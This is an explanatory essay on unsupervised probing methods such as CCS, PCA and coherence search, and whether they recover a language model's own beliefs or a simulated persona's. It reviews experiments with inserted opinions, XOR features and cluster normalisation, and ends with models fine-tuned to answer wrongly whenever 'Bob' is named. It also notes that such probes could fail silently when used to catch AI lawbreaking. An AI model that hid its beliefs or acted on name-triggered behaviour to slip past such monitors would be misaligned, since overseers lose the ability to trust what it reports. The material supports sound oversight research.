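The theorems and the argument about coherent personas show that a consistency search could return someone else's beliefs, but not that it will. Researchers can test this by giving a character in the text a known opinion and checking whether a method's answers match that opinion or the truth. Farquhar and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that are now old, and Canavan and colleagues ran more realistic versions in 2026. The character in the 2023 experiments is also named Alice, but she is a different character from the rheumatologist and classifies film reviews and short texts.

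### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: T5-11B, which had appeared in the original CCS experiments; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger DeepMind model from March 2022. For each experiment they wrote a default prompt and a modified one, then trained CCS probes on the activations from each. They also tried PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences between the two texts of each pair into two clusters. They used a probe with random coefficients as a floor for accuracy and one fitted to the correct answers as a ceiling.

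They ran every method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, the seed changed only the probe's initial coefficients. Burns and colleagues had reported only the probe with the lowest loss, which hides how much the answers depend on those coefficients.

In the simplest experiment, which had no character, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in half the contrast pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. With the default prompt, all three unsupervised methods accurately classified film reviews as positive or negative from Chinchilla's activations. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the final word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, a substantial number of them perfectly. A plot of the activations still showed the difference between positive and negative reviews, but the difference between the two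 words was larger.

When the task was to name the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the topic in Chinchilla's activations despite the added words. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by these words than the other models, though some of its CCS probes tracked them. Nobody would add "Banana" to a real dataset, but real questions may contain patterns that researchers don't notice. In their post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues give the example of questions that all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

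They then replaced the words with an opinion. The new prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. It then gives the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It asks for the reader's opinion and ends with "I think it is positive" in one text of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other. Since Alice is right half the time, a method that always followed her would be 50% accurate at predicting the review's sentiment and 100% accurate at predicting her opinion.

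On Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review, at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues tried. Results on the other datasets and on T5-11B were mostly similar. For T5-FLAN-XXL, stating the opinion once had too little effect, so the researchers stated it five times, with additions such as "She says it's clearly positive". Even then, some of the model's CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion and others predicted the review's sentiment. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made this model more robust.

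The wording of the prompt probably contributed to this result. If everyone copies Alice's answers, the person who says "I think it is" presumably does too, so the ending that agrees with her is more likely whatever the review says. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion may be detecting the model's prediction of what this speaker will say. That would still be a belief the model attributes to someone, but few real texts would make such a belief so prominent.

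These results seem unlikely to be specific to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions.

### How a linear probe can follow Alice

Samuel Marks, a reader of the post about these experiments, doubted that the "Banana" result was possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would score both 1 or both 0. The consistency term would then be 1 for every pair, so training should avoid such a probe.

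Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied under the post that the probe detects a combination of the word and the answer. It gives a high score to texts with the answer "positive" that end in "Banana", and to texts with the answer "negative" that end in "Shed". This is an exclusive or (XOR), since the score is high when a text ends in "Banana" or has the answer "negative", but not both.

A hypothetical network with three activations shows why normalisation doesn't remove this combination. The first activation is 1 if the answer in the text is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The second is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The third is the product of the other two.

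| Text | Answer | Answer after normalisation | Word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "negative", Banana | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "positive", Shed | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative", Shed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Half the texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the average "positive" text has activations (1, 0, 0) and the average "negative" text has (−1, 0, 0). Subtracting these averages sets the answer activation to zero everywhere and leaves the word and the product unchanged. The word is the same in both texts of a pair, so only the product can give them opposite scores. It is 1 and −1 in "Banana" pairs and −1 and 1 in "Shed" pairs. A linear probe with a large coefficient on the product therefore has almost no loss, and it answers yes to every "Banana" question and no to every "Shed" question.

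If we replace the final word with Alice's opinion, the product shows whether the answer agrees with her. A truth probe also has to detect this kind of match, so Shah saw no obvious way to remove the unwanted combinations with more normalisation without also removing the one CCS is meant to find.

All this requires the network to have computed the product itself. Shah suggested that it might do so because later layers could then compute any yes-or-no function of the two properties as a weighted sum of the three activations plus a constant. Such a function has four values, one for each combination of the properties, and the constant and three coefficients can be set to match any four values. He said that unpublished plots of the activations supported this explanation but that the wider claim was speculation.

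Marks set out to refute Shah's claim, which he thought was absurd, but concluded that Shah was right (*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, 2024). He gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word not" was true, although the model has no obvious use for this information. Marks then subtracted separate averages from the activations for statements with and without "not", much as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". After that, the probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect the combination.

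To test whether a large network will contain almost any combination by accident, Marks shuffled the network's weights and trained new probes. Their accuracy on the combination was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one of the properties is present, since this gives the right answer in three of the four cases. The original result therefore depends on something the network learned in training.

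It is less clear what the probe detected. A commenter on Marks's post suggested that the network may represent one property slightly differently when the other is present, because the same parts of the network help compute both. A probe could detect this difference even if the network never used the combination. Another commenter tried a similar test on a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews, and reported at most 75% accuracy in early results. Combinations may therefore be easier to detect in some models or texts than in others.

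In Marks's data, the combination was also much less prominent than the properties it combined. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third directions that PCA found, while the combination began to appear only around the sixth. This is less of an obstacle to CCS than it seems, because normalisation removes the answer, and the word doesn't differ within a pair. The directions left for CCS to find are then mainly combinations, including both agreement with Alice and the truth.

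### Beliefs or matching words

The XOR explanation also suggests a less interesting reading of the Alice result. The prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive" and then either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". A probe could follow her opinion just by detecting whether the same word appears in both places. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote and say they don't know whether the feature tracks the beliefs of the simulated character.

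Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the question being asked. The task is to choose which of two topics describes a short text, and the prompt begins with three examples of Alice's answers. She correctly labels a text about an album but mislabels two texts about companies. The prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. A fourth text follows without an answer from Alice, and each half of the contrast pair fills in one of the two possible answers. In the default version, all three of her example answers are correct.

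Half of the fourth texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which of a probe's two groups meant "correct". This way, a probe that tracked Alice's opinion would be accurate on most topics but wrong about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes showed this pattern. The rest were accurate about companies too. PCA and k-means were also mostly accurate, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for texts about companies.

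This evidence comes from Chinchilla alone. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate with both prompts, and T5-11B's had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried and failed to replicate the result on three other models, where ordinary CCS remained accurate. Their models are much smaller than Chinchilla, so they may have been worse at predicting what Alice would say, but the original result may also depend on details of its set-up.

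The prompt's ending also makes the result hard to interpret. Both texts in a pair end with "Alice says" and one of the two choices. If the text is about a company, Alice would choose the wrong topic, so the sentence reporting that choice is true in the story. A probe whose answers match Alice's choice has arguably found which sentence is true, and a probe that returns the right topic has found something else. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that CCS detects a character's beliefs rather than the truth. It is better evidence that the answers are unstable, because the same model, prompt and training procedure gave two different sets of answers depending on the probe's starting coefficients.

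Farquhar and colleagues also looked for beliefs that no prompt had described. They wrote propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, then checked whether CCS would find the beliefs of people who held that stance. According to their post, they got many inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. They suggest that Chinchilla may have been too weak to detect the pattern, their code may have had a bug, or CCS may not have found any stable direction. They also say that the features definitely failed to carry over from the training questions to the questions used to interpret them, and that this may explain the whole result.

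After this failure, the researchers were less confident in their original hypothesis, but most still gave it a probability of 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%. They report no case in which CCS clearly found the beliefs of real groups that a model had learned about in pre-training. When their probes tracked something other than the truth, it was a word or a character's opinion that the researchers had put in the text.

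### Changing only the instructions

A prompt can also change the answers without containing anyone's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. A longer version first tells the reader to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. Another version addresses the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

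On Chinchilla, both longer prompts made the methods more accurate, especially PCA and k-means. One of these prompts doesn't mention the professor, so the improvement doesn't depend on a named character. The differences were less systematic for the T5 models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't need an instruction in the prompt to take questions literally.

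Another reading is that the default prompt doesn't specify whose judgement the word "true" expresses. Many people who wrote about cracking knuckles would have called the myth true, and the instructions make it less likely that the speaker is one of them. Either way, the researchers could tell which prompt worked better only because they had the correct answers.

### A professor's opinion and political leaning

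Canavan and colleagues wanted tests closer to the situations in which people would use these methods. They ran most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B without post-training. They tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, and also trained a probe on labelled answers to a much easier task, which was comparing the sizes of numbers.

In one task, the model sees a maths problem with two solutions, one of them correct, and a claim that the first is more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues added a line in which the writer is unsure but says a professor gave a particular number as the answer. The number came from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In separate experiments, they changed only the punctuation or the tense of one solution.

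| Added to the maths task | Fall in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | over 10 percentage points |
| One solution has unusual punctuation | under 5 |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | under 2 |

Their explanation is that the professor's agreement stands out more in the activations than style does. The effect is much smaller than in the 2023 film reviews, where accuracy fell to chance. If a method is normally 80% accurate but follows the professor on a third of the questions, where it is right half the time, its overall accuracy falls ten points, to ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70%.

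A method whose accuracy falls might have found the model's own belief, changed by the professor's testimony, rather than the professor's belief. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so a model that is unsure of a solution has good reason to take the professor's answer as evidence. The professor in this dataset is right only half the time, but the model has no way to detect this. A character whose opinion carried no information, such as one described as guessing by coin toss, would help to separate these explanations, although such a character might also be less salient.

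Another of the experiments has no character, so this ambiguity doesn't affect it. It uses LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing. Most methods' answers still did when the question was whether the statement was factually correct, and the only exceptions were some combinations of PCA probes.

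Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in comments from news sites. When used to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

The LIAR result comes closer than any other in either paper to finding a group's views without inserting them in the text, but it doesn't show that the methods found attributed beliefs. A feature for "this statement is left-wing" describes the statement, and a network could compute it from vocabulary and topic without representing what anyone thinks. Answers based on this feature would still look much like a partisan's, because left-wing readers are presumably more likely to accept left-wing statements.

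Canavan and colleagues also checked whether the methods show uncertainty when they should. They mixed solutions to maths problems with claims about politics that have no objective answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and ran the methods on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, a method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. They measured this as

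relative confidence = ½ · Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of the scores on maths and politics. The value is 1 if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the scores on both subjects have the same distribution. Every unsupervised method scored below 0.6, and so did those that used labels from the easy task, even though some distinguished correct from incorrect maths solutions well.

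The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report in a summary of their work that bootstrapped prompting ended up treating every politically liberal answer as correct. A researcher using Burns's test to look for the candidate that was confident on questions people can't settle might well have selected these answers.

Newer work on long conversations also found that CCS follows context. Lampinen and colleagues, whose factual probe on Gemma 3 reversed during a conversation about AI consciousness, report that CCS usually beats chance when nothing comes before the questions, but usually does worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation it has just followed. A method that had only lost the signal would score around 50%, so scores below that suggest that the probe's answers changed with the role. CCS was also not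 consistently reliable on general factual questions after a long conversation, so the role can't explain all of its errors.

### Attempted fixes

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, works as follows:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar ones.
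3. Normalise each cluster separately, subtracting the average "positive" text and the average "negative" text of that cluster.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result as usual.

In the example with three activations, averaging a pair cancels the answer and the product but keeps the word, so the pairs form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Within the "Banana" cluster, the product is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the cluster's averages turns all of these into zeros. Whether the answer is right still varies within the cluster, so the subtraction doesn't remove that information.

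Using Mistral-7B and film reviews with random words added, Laurito and colleagues raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe fitted to the correct answers reached 94%.

The method could also remove the truth signal. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so a network could represent "this review is positive" in both, and averaging wouldn't cancel it. If that were the most prominent difference between pairs, the clusters would separate positive reviews from negative ones. All the questions in a cluster would then have the same right answer, so normalising the cluster would remove the truth signal. The gains on film reviews suggest this mostly didn't happen there.

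Real networks may also keep more of the signal than this simple picture predicts. Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA on only incorrect maths solutions, which should have removed the truth signal in the same way. To their surprise, the methods were at least as accurate as when trained on a balanced set. Training on only correct solutions made them clearly less accurate.

Canavan and colleagues applied cluster normalisation to the maths problems with a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement. This may be because the professor names a different number each time, so no repeated word like "Banana" separates the pairs into clusters. Laurito and colleagues, who proposed the method, say it doesn't address the difference between knowledge and simulated knowledge.

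Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, hoping that at least one tracked the truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or successive directions from PCA. In one version, each new probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing combination on more than half the questions and −1 otherwise. With this weighting, the combined score could easily reflect whichever feature influences the most probes, which may not be the truth.

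Their other version weights each probe by the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one on the easy number comparisons. The weight grows exponentially with this chance, so a probe at 0.9 counts e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as much as a probe at 0.6. Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided following political leaning on LIAR, which also shows that Llama 3.1 8B's activations contained some usable information about the facts, but they still followed the competing feature on the news comments.

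They also trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus a supervised loss for the easy ones. Ideally, the CCS loss would lead the probe to features that matter in the hard questions, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth. On LIAR, this probe still matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The easy labels can rule out a probe that gets number comparisons wrong, but they don't distinguish a partisan from a fact-checker, because nearly any persona would agree about which of two numbers is larger.

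## Will the model's own beliefs stand out more strongly than a persona's?

When a text contained a character's opinion or a political slant, the unsupervised methods often found that instead of the truth, because it stood out more in the activations. These methods could still work in the cases that matter if a model's own beliefs usually stand out more than anyone else's. Whether they do depends partly on what "stand out" means, since researchers use "salience" and "prominence" for several different things.

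### What salience means

At least four properties go by the name of salience:

- Variance in the activations, meaning how much of the variation across a set of texts a feature accounts for. PCA looks for this.
- Ease of linear reading, meaning how accurately a linear probe can recover the feature.
- Simplicity of the computation, meaning how little work the network has to do to get from the text to the feature.
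- What training reaches first, when many probes have an equally low loss.

A hypothetical network shows how these can disagree. Suppose a set of questions covers two topics equally, and a persona shares the model's own answers on one topic but gives the opposite answers on the other. In the "Yes" texts, one activation is 3 if the persona would say yes and −3 if she would say no, but its sign is wrong on one question in ten. Another activation is 1 if the model's own answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and its sign is always right. In the "No" texts, both activations have the opposite sign.

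| Sense of salience | Persona's answers | Model's own answers | More salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 | Persona's |
| Accuracy of a linear reading | 90% | 100% | Own |
| Computation needed | Own answer, then a check of the topic | Own answer | Own |
| Random starts from which CCS arrives there | about 80% | about 20% | Persona's |

The last row follows from how CCS training begins. The probe multiplies the activations by coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ and adds the results, so each sum combines 3θ₁ and θ₂ with varying signs. To make the probe confident, training has to move these sums away from zero. The larger term determines which side of zero a sum is on, so increasing its coefficient lowers the loss on every pair. Changes to the other coefficient cancel out, because the persona and the model agree on only half the questions. If the probe starts in a random direction, the persona's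 term, 3θ₁, is larger about 80% of the time. Something similar may explain why the probes of Farquhar and colleagues gave different answers when only their starting coefficients differed.

The ranking by variance also depends on how researchers scale the activations. Farquhar and colleagues subtract each activation's average, then divide by its standard deviation. In this example, that would turn the persona's 3s into 1s and remove her advantage. The scaling would have less effect in a network that spreads her answers over many activations, because together those activations would still account for more of the variance.

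Similar differences appear in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one number in the list, and the hard one was whether four other numbers had an odd sum. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists, using a linear readout of its last internal layer. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. The first two PCA directions showed almost no trace of the hard property, even though the network was using it. Pushing the activations along the hard property's direction flipped the network's answers about that property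 without changing its other answers.

The order of learning explains part of the gap, since training the network on the hard property first narrowed it but didn't close it. In image classifiers, the property learned first didn't always take up the most variance. ResNets, a common type of image network, learned an object's shape more slowly than its colour, yet shape took up the most variance in one of their later layers. In a similar type of network without the ResNets' shortcut connections, colour took up more variance than shape. A claim that a model's own beliefs are salient therefore needs to specify the sense of salience, because evidence for one sense may not support another.

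### Why the model's own beliefs might stand out

One argument that the model's own beliefs will stand out more is that they are useful more often. A model can use its own information about the world to predict almost any text, but a particular persona's views help only when that persona might be speaking. Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance in the network's representations than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network output both perfectly.

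This supports the argument, but part of the effect may arise because a feature's variance depends on how often it is present. A feature that is 1 in half the examples and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.25, while one that is 1 in a tenth of them has a variance of 0.09. A persona who rarely appears in the pre-training text does not have this disadvantage if every question in the set mentions her.

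A commenter on Burns's post about the CCS paper made a different argument. If a network represents truth linearly, a probe only has to read it off, which is far simpler than calculating answers that look true, as the cheating reporters in the ELK problem do. The commenter expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything simpler than such a calculation, and so didn't expect other truth-like features to be a big problem. They gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would remain the simpler option for at least some time after models surpass people. But they were less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims about those things so simply, and wanted researchers to test this.

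The simplicity argument is strongest against a reporter that has to simulate a human itself. It is much weaker against a linear probe, because once the network has computed a persona's belief, the probe can read that belief as easily as the truth.

The argument could still apply to the computation inside the network. To work out what Alice, the rheumatologist, thinks about a drug, the network might start from its own view and then adjust for her suspicion of new drugs, so its own view would take less computation than hers. But the network could learn that people believe the myth about cracking knuckles directly from the many texts that repeat it, without first working out whether the myth is true.

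Networks may learn to represent truth linearly because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues argue this in work that includes experiments on artificial data, which Lampinen and colleagues cite in their paper on conversations with Gemma 3. The same process could produce directions for personas. A claim that the Moon landings were faked, for example, probably appears most often near other claims that the same people accept.

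### What a human would say

These arguments compare the model's own beliefs with those of a particular persona. "What a human would say" is a stronger competitor because it helps predict human text on every subject. The frequency argument therefore doesn't count against it, and may even favour it, since the training text records what people say more directly than it records the facts.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a later paper with Burns as first author, studies whether a strong model can outperform the weaker supervisor that labels its training data. It also describes a related risk, which it calls "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a superhuman model trained on human labels might imitate its supervisors, including their mistakes, instead of using what it knows. The paper warns that its results may be too optimistic,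 because imitation may be less of a problem in its experiments than it will be with human supervisors.

One of those experiments does support the hope that a model's own abilities will stand out. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplied labels for a stronger network that had seen no classification labels in pre-training. The stronger network became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, so training on faulty labels brought out an ability nobody had demonstrated to it. But this network had no particular reason to have learned how AlexNet would label a picture, whereas a language model spends its entire pre-training learning what people would say.

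### How context changes the ranking

The experiments with inserted opinions showed that a single added sentence can change which feature a method finds. Longer contexts can also change what a probe measures, even if researchers fit it using labels.

In the Gemma 3 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a probe for factual answers using questions with no preceding context. They then told the model it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores on new science questions reversed. The researchers suggest that the probe may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, because post-training normally makes that the factual answer.

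They added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data so that it would separate the two. This probe's scores stayed fairly stable on basic science questions but reversed on questions about the model's consciousness. The stable scores are some evidence that the network has a view of basic science that doesn't depend on its role. But in a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, its scores clearly swung back and forth after a few turns. A researcher who had tested the probe only on science questions, even with opposite-day prompts, would have had little warning of these swings.

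The dataset also matters. Canavan and colleagues used the methods to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The methods did poorly even when half the sequences were safe, which the researchers attribute to prominent features such as the length of the answer. An irrelevant property of the data can thus easily stand out more than the one a researcher wants, even without a persona.

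Nothing in a method's output would reveal that it had found the wrong feature. A researcher could check how much more prominent the top direction is than the next one, but a large gap shows only that the direction is prominent. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people used these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, a failure could stay hidden until it had catastrophic results.

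### Questions that nobody can check

A researcher might use questions with known answers to confirm that the model's own beliefs stand out, then trust the method on other questions. The method could fail on those questions even if the model's own beliefs do stand out on the first set.

Suppose one activation represents the model's own answer to medical questions and another represents Alice's. On the questions people can check, the model's own answers have values 2 and −2, Alice's have values 1.5 and −1.5, and the two always agree. PCA finds a direction that combines the two activations with coefficients 0.8 and 0.6. The method gets every answer right, and the model's own belief contributes more to the score than Alice's.

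Now suppose that the model has weaker evidence about the untested molecule, so its own yes has a value of only 1. Alice distrusts new drugs and is as confident as before, so her no has a value of −1.5. The score is

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.1,

and the method returns Alice's no. Had the model's own answer kept its value of 2, the score would have been 0.7, which means yes. Perfect accuracy on the questions people can check didn't reveal which way the method would go on this one.

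*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a reason to expect a model's own answers to be weaker on such questions. The training text contains many examples of people doing the tasks that researchers now use for testing, but it may contain no examples of abilities beyond any human's. If so, those abilities would be latent, which the paper suggests may make them harder to elicit.

The ranking could also change in favor of the model's own beliefs, because the feature for a persona's beliefs should be close to zero on hard questions if she has no opinion about them. Like Burns's test for "I don't know", this wouldn't help with a persona who is confident and wrong.

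### What coherence adds to salience

Wen and colleagues accept the criticism that many prominent features satisfy CCS's consistency rule. They say ICM, their search for coherent labels, addresses this problem through mutual predictability, which should favour labels that reflect a single concept.

Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions to test how much it contributes. On TruthfulQA, the results got only moderately worse, but on Alpaca, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Removing the rule often made the results less reliable without lowering the best ones, so they consider mutual predictability the most important part of the method. ICM's success then depends mostly on which concept best helps the model predict one label from the others, which is another form of salience.

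The researchers acknowledge that ICM can't elicit a concept or skill unless it is salient to the pre-trained model. They designed the test with poems about the sun to be impossible for this reason, and ICM did no better than chance on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only those in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun.

Always preferring the poem about the sun therefore involves no contradictions, and a model that noticed the pattern might even predict the labels easily from one another. ICM's failure shows that coherence can't make up for a lack of salience. The test doesn't show what happens when two salient concepts both fit the question, as they do when a model represents both what is true and what a persona thinks is true.

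Wen and colleagues found that, on TruthfulQA, ICM came closer to the results with correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than with the 8-billion-parameter one, so truth may become more salient as models improve. But larger models should also be better at predicting what people think, so we can't infer from this result which set of beliefs will stand out more.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* measures the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability, and connects coherence to simplicity. A set with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe, so the most coherent set also has the shortest description.

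The shortest description isn't necessarily the truth. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 2 chance that the writer of some answers is truthful and a 1 in 32 chance that the writer follows a certain doctrine. Specifying the truthful writer then takes 1 bit, and specifying the doctrinaire writer takes 5 bits. Suppose also that, once the model knows the writer, it gives each of the truthful writer's answers a probability of 0.95 and each of the doctrinaire writer's answers 0.99, because the doctrine is so predictable. Each answer then takes about 0.074 bits for the truthful writer and 0.0145 bits for the doctrinaire writer.

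| Number of questions | Truthful writer's answers | Doctrinaire writer's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 8.4 bits | 6.4 bits |

Once there are at least 68 questions, the doctrine's answers have a shorter description than the truthful ones. ICM could favour the doctrine with fewer questions, because it predicts each label from all the others, and these may already show who the writer is. The numbers are invented, but facts about unrelated subjects are often hard to predict from one another, while the claims of a simple doctrine are easy to predict. In such cases, a search for the most coherent answers may favour the persona's.

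### The comparison with disentangled representations

Researchers who work on images have studied a similar problem. They want a network to describe each picture with a list of numbers, each corresponding to one real property, such as an object's colour or position. This is called a disentangled representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can learn one from unlabelled data alone without built-in assumptions about both the method and the data.

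A simple case shows the idea. Suppose two independent properties, z₁ and z₂, determine each picture, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same distribution as z₁ and z₂, which can be recovered from them exactly. A process that starts from u and v can therefore produce the same collection of pictures. But u and v each mix both properties, so changing z₁ changes both of them. No number of unlabelled pictures could show which pair is the real one. The theorem applies to two or more independent properties that vary continuously, and it shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist.

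Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets to test how well existing methods exploit it. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset.

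Farquhar and colleagues call their result analogous. In both cases, many solutions satisfy the objective equally well, and built-in tendencies determine which one a method returns. The theorem doesn't carry over to beliefs, because it concerns what someone can learn from the data alone, and researchers who study a language model can also examine how its network computes a feature and what happens when they change it. But people can't label the question about the molecule to check a representation, as they can the colour of an object in a picture.

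Anyone who relies on salience to find a model's own beliefs is making a built-in assumption of this kind, namely that the network represents its own beliefs more strongly than any persona's, by whatever measure the method uses. This may often be true, particularly for well-known facts and in texts where no persona has a strong opinion. But consistency gives no reason to expect it to be true for a question like the one about the molecule, where Alice is confident and nobody can check the answer.

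## What other evidence could tell the model's own beliefs apart?

Consistency and salience can both lead a method to a persona's beliefs, so researchers need some other kind of evidence. Farquhar and colleagues end their post about CCS with three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about unsupervised consistency methods:

- a demonstration, from the workings of the network, that it encodes an agent's own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates
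- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to identify the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered

None of the losses described so far meets the requirement, since a coherent persona can do well on all of them. A confident, sincere persona can also pass both of Burns's tests, which were attempts at an objective check. Most of the newer evidence is about how networks encode the two kinds of belief, and researchers have usually needed labels to gather it. Farquhar and colleagues think labels are probably a good starting point for a method meant to work in typical cases rather than the worst case.

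### What labels on easy questions can rule out

Researchers can train a probe on questions they know the answers to, then use it on questions they can't answer. Training will move the probe away from the beliefs of a persona who gets the training questions wrong. For example, if several of these questions are about the shape of the Earth, a probe that reads a flat-earther's beliefs will have a high loss.

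To exclude a persona, the labels have to cover the subjects it is wrong about. A flat-earther can compare numbers correctly. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, labels on number comparisons didn't stop probes from following political leaning. Labels on more subjects exclude more personas, but they never exclude one who errs only on hard questions, such as Alice, the rheumatologist who is wrong about the untested molecule.

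Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same limit. Researchers can test a representation's accuracy only on settled claims. This excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would like to know what a model thinks of them. Among settled claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. To separate these two, a researcher would need to label as true a claim that scientists don't accept, and to have good grounds for that label, the researcher would have to know something the scientists don't.

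If the labels for easy questions fit both the truth and a persona's beliefs, inductive biases determine which one the probe learns to track. Researchers can measure this if they have the answers to hard questions and train the probe without them.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained these models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. This Alice is neither the rheumatologist nor the reviewer in the DeepMind prompts.

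Bob's mistakes follow rules. When he checks an addition problem, he accepts the result if its first digit is one too high, as in 345 + 213 = 658. He judges whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich. To decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never".

The researchers fitted probes on prompts with Alice and then tested them on prompts with Bob. The model gives the correct answer in Alice's prompts, so a probe fitted on them could learn to detect either the truth or the model's upcoming output. These two differ in Bob's prompts. In the hardest test, the researchers fitted probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

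They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them the wrong way round scores 0. They then calculated

gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

where A is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts. The floor comes from a probe fitted to Bob's answers in his own prompts, and the ceiling from one fitted to the correct answers in Alice's. In the hardest test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the way up.

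| Method | Alice's prompts to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Labelled probe on the question alone | 81% | 68% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

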